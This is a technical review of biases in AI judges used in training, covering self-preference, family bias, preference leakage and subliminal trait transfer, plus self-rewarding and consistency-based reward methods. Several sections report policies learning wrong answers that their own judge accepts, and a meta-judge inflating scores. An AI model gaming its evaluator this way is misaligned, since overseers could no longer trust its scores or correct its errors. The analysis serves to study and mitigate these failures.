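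In a further experiment, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters learned from smaller models' labels and improved more on tasks where their mistakes had differed from the labeller's. After adjusting for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.35. This fits the idea that labels help most when they contain information the learner lacks. However, none of these experiments changed similarity while holding ability fixed, so they do not prove that similarity was the cause.

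A judge from a different developer may be less independent of the policy than it seems. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among instruction-tuned models. The models came from a public leaderboard and date from early 2025 or before.

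### Preference leakage

Training data can also give two models shared preferences, even without a common base. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of a smaller pretrained model, either Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers, producing one student for each large model. The large models judged the students against one another on two standard sets of open-ended questions.

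To measure bias, Li and colleagues compared the win rates that two judges gave to the same student. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each prefer their own student to the other's 60% of the time. Each student then wins 60% of the time with its own judge and 40% with the other, an average of 50%. Its own judge's rate is 10 percentage points above that average, which is 20% of 50, so the score is 20%. Both judges see the same students, so differences in the students' quality do not produce a positive score.

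The next table shows how the score varied with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers. It covers the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, with Mistral-7B as the student.

| Relationship | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

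In the inheritance tests, the first student wrote training answers for a second student, which the original large model then judged. The bias was almost as large after this extra step, even when the second student learned from different prompts. In the "same series" test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the "different series" test, the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The bias fell from 8.9% in the first of these tests to 2.8% in the second, which suggests that more closely related models share more preferences, but the older judges were also weaker, which could have contributed to the drop.

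The bias was small or absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with scores of −0.1% when Mistral was the student and 1.7% when Qwen was. The score also fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models supplied only preference labels and the student learned from them through DPO. This test is the closest of these to AI feedback, and it suggests that a policy picks up much less of a judge's preferences from one round of training on its labels than from imitating its answers. Many training recipes combine the two methods, as Constitutional AI did when it fine-tuned the policy on rewritten answers before the AI feedback began.

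Much of the bias appears to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' writing, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students wrote an answer in 82.4% of cases. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### How much self-preference survives a fair comparison

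Many studies have reported that judges prefer their own answers, but a judge may also vote for its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. In that case, it should vote for another model's wrong answer just as often.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by swapping the author. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same competitor, and repeated the vote. For question $x$, the measure of self-preference is

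$$d(x) = P_x(\text{own}) - P_x(\text{replacement})$$

where $P_x(\text{own})$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the competitor's better one, and $P_x(\text{replacement})$ is the probability that it votes for the replacement over that same better answer.

On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9%, but this does not by itself show a bias toward its own errors, because it gave other models' wrong answers 4.7 points more. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1%, which was 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, although it had failed on only 20 problems.

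Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, 16 models and nine datasets, only 10.4% of the reported self-preference exceeded this baseline, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Comparison with the baseline removed almost all of the bias on mathematics and about two-thirds of it on judgments of truthfulness. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still favoured their own wrong answers. Larger models tended to have more of the remaining bias.

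The 10.4% may be somewhat too low. Roytburg and colleagues matched replacements by whether they had lost to the same competitor, but did not require them to come from an unrelated family. If a Qwen judge also favours other Qwen models, a Qwen replacement would make the judge's self-preference look smaller.

The other 89.6% also matters for training, though, because a judge that passes a wrong answer does the same damage whether the problem was too hard for it or the answer resembled its own. An unrelated judge of similar ability would fix only the part that depends on authorship, while a more capable judge could also reduce the rest. This agrees with Wang's finding that a stronger related judge was safer than a weak unrelated one.

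### Preference for a model's own family

A policy and its judge are usually different models by the time training begins, so a judge's preference for its own model family is closer to the situation in training than strict self-preference. This preference is hard to measure because a judge may support its own family more than others simply because that family's answers are better. Comparing the two levels of support therefore doesn't separate bias from quality.

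*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the obvious method of measuring bias can mislead. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers to 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments. The obvious method gave Qwen a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi almost none, but these figures had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall quality.

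The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. If $P(j, f)$ is the average support that judges from family $j$ give to answers from family $f$, their measure for four families is

$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The judges, none of which scored its own answers, favored answers from related models. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 points. Qwen's lift was the same, and the lifts ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an overall average of 6.7. The preference remained when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for which answer people had preferred, using 248 pairs on which two human readers agreed.

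In 55.4% of cases, however, the judges changed their choice when the order of the two answers was reversed. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which keeps a preference for the first position from being mistaken for family bias but also hides any real family bias in those cases.

Familiarity with the text may explain much of the effect of family. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in answers from their own family as to tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. The link may not be causal, since a common cause could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated. But a shared base could plausibly lead to shared errors this way, because two models with the same pretraining tend to assign high probability to the same wording and the same wrong claims.

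Recent commercial models also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from practising clinicians, then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the difference slightly.

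Widening the comparison to both models from each developer gave a similar result of 1.27 places, but this average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it does not show a separate preference for the developer's other model. The study also lacks a completed check by physicians, so it can't rule out that some judges ranked their own answers higher because they noticed real merits that the others missed.

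Self-preference is less uniform in other measurements. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as nearly equal. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, consistently choosing them in 19.3% of these pairs, against a baseline of 42.2% for comparable pairs written by other models. These results depend on the outside judges' scores. If those judges overrated Claude's answers, then Claude's answer was actually the weaker one in many of the pairs they scored as nearly equal.

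Human ratings avoid that problem. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of the 12 combinations of a judge and a related model it tested, the judge favoured its own family. The bias was clearest for naturalness and overall quality. Lu and colleagues also found that judges pass more wrong answers from their own family. Together, these findings make it fairly well established that judges tend to favour their own family, though there are exceptions and the size of the bias depends heavily on the judge.

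This bias affects training less directly than these figures suggest. In GRPO, and usually in DPO, every answer the judge compares comes from the same policy. If the judge added half a point to everything a related policy wrote, the bonus would cancel out when the algorithm subtracted the group's average. It would not cancel out if developers kept every answer above a fixed score. The damage comes from uneven bias, for example when the judge gives a larger bonus to a familiar mistake than to a correct but unusual answer. The link with predictable text suggests that this could happen, but studies that compare one model's answers with another's do not measure it.

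### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

A judge might also pass on traits unrelated to the answers it scores. This idea comes from a study of subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue number sequences. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model and generally failed when their bases differed, which suggests that the numbers carry a signal that only a closely matched network can learn from.

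Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If so, the effect may not occur when developers update all of a model's weights. The paper also notes that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose exact method is not public.

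*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge could pass its traits to a neutral student that trained only on the judge's choices between answers, not on text the judge had written. The experiments did not include judges with a different architecture from the student, so they do not show whether transfer through preference labels also requires a common base model.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended the test to scores, using GRPO. The judge was the student's own base model with an added instruction such as "You love elephants". GRPO can change a student's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal, so the researchers trained two students from identical weights on the same prompts, each with a judge that loved a different animal. They measured how much more likely each student was to name the first animal than the second,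 using the difference $B$ between the log-probabilities of the two names. Transfer is half the difference between the changes in the two students:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{1} - \Delta B_{2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta B_1$ is the change under the judge that loves the first animal and $\Delta B_2$ the change under the other judge. If $B$ rises by 0.5 in the first student and by 0.1 in the second, $S$ is 0.2, and any shift shared by both students cancels out. The paper reports that traits do pass from judge to student through the scores. Even when $S$ is positive, a student may not talk about elephants, because the probability of a name can rise without changing the answers the student writes. The researchers tracked changes in the answers separately.

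## One model that answers and judges its own answers

Developers who let the policy judge its own answers give up a fixed standard in the hope that its judging will improve along with its answers. A rise in the model's scores is then not enough to tell whether its answers have improved or its judging has become more lenient.

### How self-rewarding training works

Most later work of this kind builds on the system of Yuan and colleagues, who started from Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta. Their seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with several human-written answers and human rankings. Before the model began to train itself, the researchers fine-tuned it on 3,200 top-ranked answers to teach it to follow instructions, and on another 1,630 examples to teach it to judge. Open Assistant has no written verdicts, so a version of the model trained only to answer wrote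 them, and the researchers kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

The judge scores an answer out of five, adding a point for each of five qualities that range from basic relevance to expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. The wording of these instructions greatly affects how often the judge agrees with people. Before any training in judging, the model ranked 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people did, but only 26.6% when it used another five-point scale that described each score as a separate category.

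Each round starts with new prompts from a separate, fixed chat model. The current model writes four answers to each prompt, scores every answer three times and averages the scores. Software pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, unless their scores are equal. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO, and the updated model writes and scores the answers for the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds after the seed training, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

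| | After seed training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with people on pairs of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers with a perfect score that people also ranked highest | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
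| Accuracy on factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote them. Later models did better there too, so GPT-4's biases alone do not explain the improvement. However, accuracy on mathematics and factual questions fell slightly.

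The judge improved although the two rounds of self-training contained no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a way of following instructions, so a model that gets better at following them also gets better at judging. Still, most of the improvement came earlier, when training on human-checked verdicts raised the judge's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and self-training added another three points.

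The researchers also used an outside judge, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop each DPO run. Claude 2 compared answers from successive checkpoints on 253 prompts. Stopping this way may have limited how far the policy could exploit its own judge in each round.

### What a fixed set of ranked answers leaves out

The agreement figures come from 541 evaluation examples that stayed the same while the policy changed. If $J_t$ is the judge after round $t$, $D$ the fixed set of answers and $\pi_t$ the policy, the test measures the first of these quantities, while the next round of training depends on the second:

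$$A_t = \Pr_{(y,y')\sim D}\left[J_t \text{ ranks the pair correctly}\right] \qquad B_t = \Pr_{(y,y')\sim \pi_t}\left[J_t \text{ ranks the pair correctly}\right]$$

$A_t$ could rise while $B_t$ falls for several reasons. People wrote the answers in $D$, and answers by different people probably vary more in quality than four attempts by one model, which makes them easier to rank. Length could also mislead the judge. Longer human-written answers often reflect more effort, so a judge that favours length may do well on $D$. But a policy trained on this judge's verdicts can learn to pad its answers. The policy's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and the test set contained none of them.

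Measuring $B_t$ requires outside evidence about the current policy's answers, which is easiest to get in mathematics. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3 models on their own verdicts on their answers to GSM8K problems, then checked the answers against a key that the judge never saw. Zhou kept the policy's accuracy low by requiring a terse format with little room for reasoning. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model passed 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy was still about 20%. The next table shows how often this model and three judges not used in training accepted its wrong answers.

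| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |

In a smaller sample, the pass rate under a frozen copy of the original judge rose by nearly the same amount, from 65% to 89%, so most of the increase came from changes in the answers rather than from the judge becoming more lenient. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's pass rate barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

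The outside judges help separate shared blind spots from mistakes that are hard for any judge to see. All of them accepted more wrong answers after training, so the new mistakes were more convincing in general. But the increase was 9 points for Llama and 25 for the policy's own judge, which suggests the policy had also learned something specific to its judge. Gemma is less informative because it accepted most wrong answers from the start.

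Zhou also worked out how far a judge's pass rate can exceed the policy's accuracy. If $a$ is the accuracy, and $\text{FPR}$ and $\text{FNR}$ are the judge's false positive and false negative rates, then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap cannot be large when the policy is accurate. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was about 9 points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that test, so a small gap does not mean that a judge is good at catching mistakes.

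Changing the order of the judge's work helped far more than using a stronger judge. A judge that had to commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, while one that Zhou only told to recompute the problem accepted 71.9%. This worked because the judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself. The change in order would not help with a mistake that the model makes every time it solves the problem.

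Testing a judge on the policy's own answers can also be reassuring. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 answers from each reinforcement learning run against an answer key. Its reward, which estimates the probability that an answer is right, stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and longer answers did not earn higher rewards. The researchers had calibrated both this judge and the ordinary one in the comparison without using the policy's answers.

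### Training the judge on its own verdicts

Self-rewarding training improves the judge only as a side effect of improving the answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, added a step that trains the judge directly. The same model has a third role as meta-judge, comparing two of its own verdicts on the same answer and picking the more accurate one.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's assistant Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the judging examples from Yuan and colleagues. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored each answer 11 times. The researchers averaged these scores and adjusted for length by choosing the shortest answer among those near the top as the preferred one and the longest among those near the bottom as the rejected one.

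To train the judge, the researchers picked, for each prompt, the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the verdicts on that answer in pairs, in both orders, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The verdicts with the highest and lowest ratings formed a preference pair. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers and pairs of verdicts together.

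The table compares this method with self-rewarding training that used the same length adjustment but no meta-judge. The win rate is from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. The original assistant had a win rate of 22.9% before it learned to judge.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
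| Win rate, no meta-judge | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Judge's agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Judge's agreement with people, no meta-judge | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

The rise from 22.9% to 39.4% is large for a model of this size, and answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. Most of the gain did not depend on the meta-judge, since the version without one reached 35.5%. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing between answers with Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model. The win rate after the first round was then 24.6%, compared with 27.9% using the self-trained judge. They suspect that Starling's bias toward long answers lowered the result.

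The meta-judge became heavily biased. When two verdicts gave different scores, it preferred the higher score 63.04% of the time at first and 97.68% of the time after one round of training. It also increasingly favoured whichever verdict came first. When the scores were equal, its preference for the first verdict rose from 47.8% to 87.8%.

A biased meta-judge trains the judge to give higher scores. If one verdict gives an answer 4 points and another gives it 5, the meta-judge nearly always picks the verdict with the 5, and DPO makes verdicts like it more likely. The judge's average score for answers from the original, unchanged Llama model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. Those answers had not improved, so the rise came entirely from the judge. This fits the definition of judge drift, since the meta-judge's bias explains the rise better than improved judgment would.

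This kind of drift does not damage training immediately, because DPO uses only the order of the scores. The judge began to give scores such as 4.75, which helped to separate good answers from slightly better ones, although its instructions did not allow them. But Wu and colleagues report that as training progressed, scores approached the maximum of five, where the judge could no longer tell answers apart. They trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds, and they say that the meta-judge's preference for the first position hindered further improvement in the third.

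The third and fourth rounds trained the model only on answers, but its verdicts changed too, as one would expect when both come from the same weights. The judge's agreement with people fell from 66.6% after the second round to 63.0% after the fourth, about where it had started. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones in the test. Yuan and colleagues found that agreement rose steadily in a 70-billion-parameter model, but it did not in either version of this smaller one.

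The evidence that the judge improved on answers closer to its own is also mixed. On 170 pairs of answers from the original Llama model, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% for the untrained assistant to 57.4% after four rounds, with a margin of error of about 7 points. When the judge chose which answers to compare, agreement rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, but the version without a meta-judge reached 64.4%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge improved little at scoring answers from other sources.

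Five-point scores cause problems even without drift. When Yuan and colleagues left out the examples of judging, the model tended to give every answer a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the next. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested the same scoring instructions on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known preferences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored the better answer higher only 31.9% of the time, largely because it often gave both answers the same score. Asking the model whether an answer is good and using the probability of "Yes" as the score raised this to 69.1%. Finer scores reduce ties, but the model can still prefer the wrong answer.

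### Using disagreement as a warning

Later methods try to find unreliable verdicts without bringing in another judge. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the current model's preferences with those of the model from the previous round. Small models are poor at writing verdicts, so CREAM (short for consistency regularized self-rewarding language model) uses the reward implied by DPO. An answer's reward is how much more likely training has made it:

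$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ the starting one. Both the current and the previous model rank five answers to each prompt. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If the two models agree on eight of the ten possible pairs, $\tau$ is 0.6. CREAM converts this into a consistency rate $C = (\tau + 1)/2$, averages it over all prompts, and trains on a mixture of the original labels and their reverse:

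$$\text{loss} = C \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{labels as given}) + (1-C)\cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{labels reversed})$$

With $C = 0.8$, CREAM trains on every label as if it had an 80% chance of being right. It applies this single average to all the labels, so it does not pick out the doubtful pairs.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of science, social reasoning and mathematics questions with known answers. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, average accuracy under plain self-rewarding fell from 49.4% to 48.0% after one round and 40.1% after two, while CREAM finished at 50.5%. With Llama 3, plain self-rewarding raised accuracy from 80.2% to 80.7%, and CREAM reached 83.4%. Llama 2 reached 59.4% with an outside reward model that was helped by the known answers, so CREAM prevented the decline but did not make up for a weak judge.

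Much of that protection may come from general caution. With Llama 2, a fixed, hand-picked value of $C$ reached 50.0%, almost as good a result as with the measured rate. The measured rate made more difference with Llama 3, where the fixed value reached 81.3%.

CREAM assumes that a label is doubtful when successive versions of the model disagree about it. In plain self-rewarding they disagreed a lot, with an average $\tau$ of −0.22 after the first round of Llama 3 training. But successive versions share almost all their training, so a mistake that both make looks like a reliable label. Agreement also rose during CREAM's own training, with $C$ increasing from 0.73 to 0.92, which weakened the correction. Even then, the models ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly.

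*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures of preference within a single version of a self-rewarding model. One is the verdict the model writes, and the other is the reward implied by its DPO training. In self-rewarding runs with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first round and 52.5% in the third, close to the 50% expected by chance.

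Their method uses both signals in the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{1}[\text{the two signals agree}] \cdot L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first term trains the policy only on pairs where the signals agree. The second term pulls the signals' probabilities together when at least one signal is confident, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does so. The researchers also averaged verdicts over four versions of the judging instructions and subtracted a penalty for length.

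Over three rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Plain self-rewarding ended almost unchanged at 10.7%, and training with an outside reward model reached 15.9%. Results from a stronger starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, show why the length correction matters. Under plain self-rewarding, its ordinary win rate rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%, as its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The corrected rate peaked at 26.7% after the first round and then fell to 24.0%.

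Agreement between the two signals is stronger evidence that they are right when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 36% of pairs and both are wrong on 16%, so when they agree they are right 36/52, or 69%, of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, that figure stays at 60%. The consistency term makes agreement weaker evidence, because it trains the signals to agree whether or not they are right. Methods that reward the majority answer among the model's own attempts have the same problem.

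Zhou and colleagues found, however, that with Mistral-7B-Instruct, verdicts on which both signals agreed became more reliable on RewardBench over the rounds, while under plain self-rewarding they became less reliable. The two signals evidently carried some separate information that the model could use. But RewardBench is a fixed set, so the result doesn't show whether verdicts on the policy's newest answers also became more reliable.

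### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

Self-rewarding can also stall because the judge has to choose between answers that are increasingly close in quality. The policy writes both answers in each pair, so as it improves, the rejected answers improve along with the chosen ones. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the pairs from a self-rewarding run with Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size.

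The DPO gradient shows why this matters. For a single pair, with the same symbols as before, it is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $\hat r$ is the margin by which the model already prefers the chosen answer. The part in square brackets sets the direction of the update, raising the probability of one answer and lowering that of the other. Wang and colleagues prove that its size is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. If the answers become nearly identical to the model, the two gradients cancel and learning stops. Yuan and colleagues had already found how much the contrast matters. When they fine-tuned the model on 11,254 of its own top-scoring answers, without any rejected ones, it did not improve.

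Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers by making the rejected ones worse and the chosen ones better. The current model scores seven of its own answers and seven from the model before self-training began. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected answer and is paired with the current model's best. A temporary "future" model trained on these pairs then writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of these above its own best, that answer becomes the chosen one. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

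With Llama 3.1 8B, two rounds of this method gave a length-corrected win rate of 27.9%. Four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which take about as much compute, gave 19.9%. Most of the gain came from the old model's answers, since a version without the future model reached 25.7%. The advantage was smaller with Llama 3.1 70B, at 38.7% compared with 35.6% for ordinary self-rewarding.

The method assumes that the judge ranks the wider pairs correctly and does nothing to improve the judge. That assumption is often reasonable, because a model's early answers are usually worse than its later ones. But if the judge favours long answers, pairing a short early answer with a long later one would teach that preference more strongly. The judge's quality still limited the results. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own verdicts with those of Auto-J, an outside judge, the 13-billion-parameter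 version improved both ordinary and Temporal Self-Rewarding, while the 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging.

### What the convergence theory guarantees

Each of these repairs responds to a way in which self-rewarding can fail, which raises the question of why it works at all. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, the reward for an answer is simply its log-probability under the current policy:

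$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Each round therefore makes answers that were already likely even more so. Fu and colleagues measure how confident the model is with what they call the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. If that answer always has probability one half, $\kappa_t$ is 2, and if it always has probability one in a thousand, $\kappa_t$ is 1,000.

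They first show that one round may not be enough. For some hard problems, whatever the algorithm, the updated model gives its top answer a probability of one half or less on at least a fraction of about $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$ of prompts, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. A very unsure model has a large $\kappa_0$, so it needs very many examples. The threshold of one half matters because below it, a model that always picks the most likely next word can miss its own most likely complete answer.

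The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right]$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer, over all prompts and rounds. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both are above zero, that training can produce the best possible model, and that the regularization parameter is no more than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The second term in the brackets contains the effect of a poor starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds succeed because the model first becomes consistent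 with itself and then learns efficiently.

The formula supports this conclusion less than it seems to. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, and the second term is never larger than the first, even after one round. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the sum in the brackets. The bound is also very loose for long answers. If a model gives its preferred word a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the whole answer's probability is below one in a billion. With $c$ that small, the bound guarantees nothing unless each round has something like a billion examples, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained on a few thousand.

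The theorem also does not guarantee that the top answer is right. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 40%. With a regularization strength of 1, a perfect update squares the odds. The probability of "Sydney" rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, which counts as success under the theory. The result therefore protects only against low confidence, although Fu and colleagues describe it as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. Becoming more confident in its favourite answer makes the model more accurate if that answer is usually right, but reinforces the error if it is usually wrong.

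A judge that reasons about quality could behave differently. After writing "Sydney", the model might recall as a judge that Canberra is the capital and score "Canberra" higher, even though it was less likely to write that answer. A log-probability reward can never favour the less likely answer. The two kinds of reward probably overlap, since Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text they find predictable, so the theory may describe part of what happens in systems like those of Yuan and Wu. To cover such judges fully, the theory would need an assumption linking verdicts to quality, for example that the judge ranks most pairs from the current policy correctly. Training the judge on test results can make that assumption more plausible, but a model that learns only from its own verdicts has to satisfy it from the start and as its answers change.

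## How confident mistakes come to be rewarded

Some training methods use no written verdicts and instead reward the policy for agreeing with itself or for being confident. The judge is then as close to the policy as possible, because it is just a calculation on the policy's own output, and it adds no separate information about which answers are right.

### Rewards from agreement and confidence

Agreement methods sample a group of answers to one question and compare their final results. Let $\ell_i$ be the result of answer $i$, $p_j$ the share of answers that reach result $j$, and $m$ the most common result. The two usual rules are

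$$r_i^{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{1}[\ell_i = m], \qquad r_i^{\text{soft}} = p_{\ell_i}$$

The hard rule gives 1 to every answer that matches the majority and 0 to the rest. The soft rule gives each answer its own frequency. Confidence methods look instead at the probabilities with which the model chose its words. One of them, self-certainty, averages over an answer's tokens the KL divergence between a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary and the model's prediction for the next token:

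$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The reward is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few words. Fu and colleagues analysed a log-probability reward of the same kind.

All these rewards rely on a model's most frequent or most confident answers usually being right. This often holds in mathematics, because wrong attempts tend to scatter over many results. But Wu, Tan and colleagues observed in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the right answer is often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

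Suppose a policy answers a question ten times. Six answers give the same wrong result, three are right, and one gives a different wrong result. The last two columns show the resulting GRPO signals.

| Answer | Number | True reward | Hard reward | Soft reward | Signal, hard rule | Signal, soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong result | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.82 | +0.78 |
| Right result | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.22 | −0.89 |
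| Other wrong result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.22 | −2.00 |

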